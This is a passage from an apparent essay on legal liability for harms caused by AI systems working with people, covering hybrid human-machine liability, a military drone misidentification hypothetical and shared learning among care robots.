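| Human-assisted machine cognition | Nobody on board is in charge, and a licensed operator must deal with problems | The home is liable for the robot's wrong decision, or the rule for hybrids if nobody can separate the worker's part |

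The nurse who reads a number on a screen and the remote worker probably aren't part of a hybrid in Beckers and Teubner's sense, because an investigator can trace what each of them contributed. The rule for hybrids is more useful for cases like a brain-computer interface, or a nurse and a program that have worked out a plan together over an hour of conversation.

If courts treat a system as a hybrid whenever no one can tell who contributed what, and companies then pay only a share of the damages, a supplier whose share would be small has a reason to keep poor records. Courts could avoid this by refusing to treat a system as a hybrid when better logs would have shown who did what.

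Walker-Munro and Assaad also want liability to depend on how the human and the machine interact, but in military teams. In one of their hypothetical cases, a pilot attacks a convoy because uncrewed drones have identified the vehicles as legitimate targets, and an investigation finds that the convoy was carrying refugees. If the pilot could see the convoy and ignored signs that it was civilian, it seems fair to hold the pilot liable. If the pilot had only the drones' assessment to rely on, the case is closer to Beckers and Teubner's first rule, and the armed forces that sent the drones should be held responsible.

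The third rule has no counterpart in the care-home arrangements, because each of them involves one decision about one man. But care robots from several suppliers might exchange data and learn from one another's cases. If they all learned to treat fluent speech as proof that a resident was thinking clearly, residents in dozens of homes could suffer before anyone noticed, and it might be impossible to tell which robot had started it. A fund would pay those families without years of litigation, but it would give suppliers little reason to prevent the next such failure unless each supplier's contribution rose with the harm its robots were involved in.
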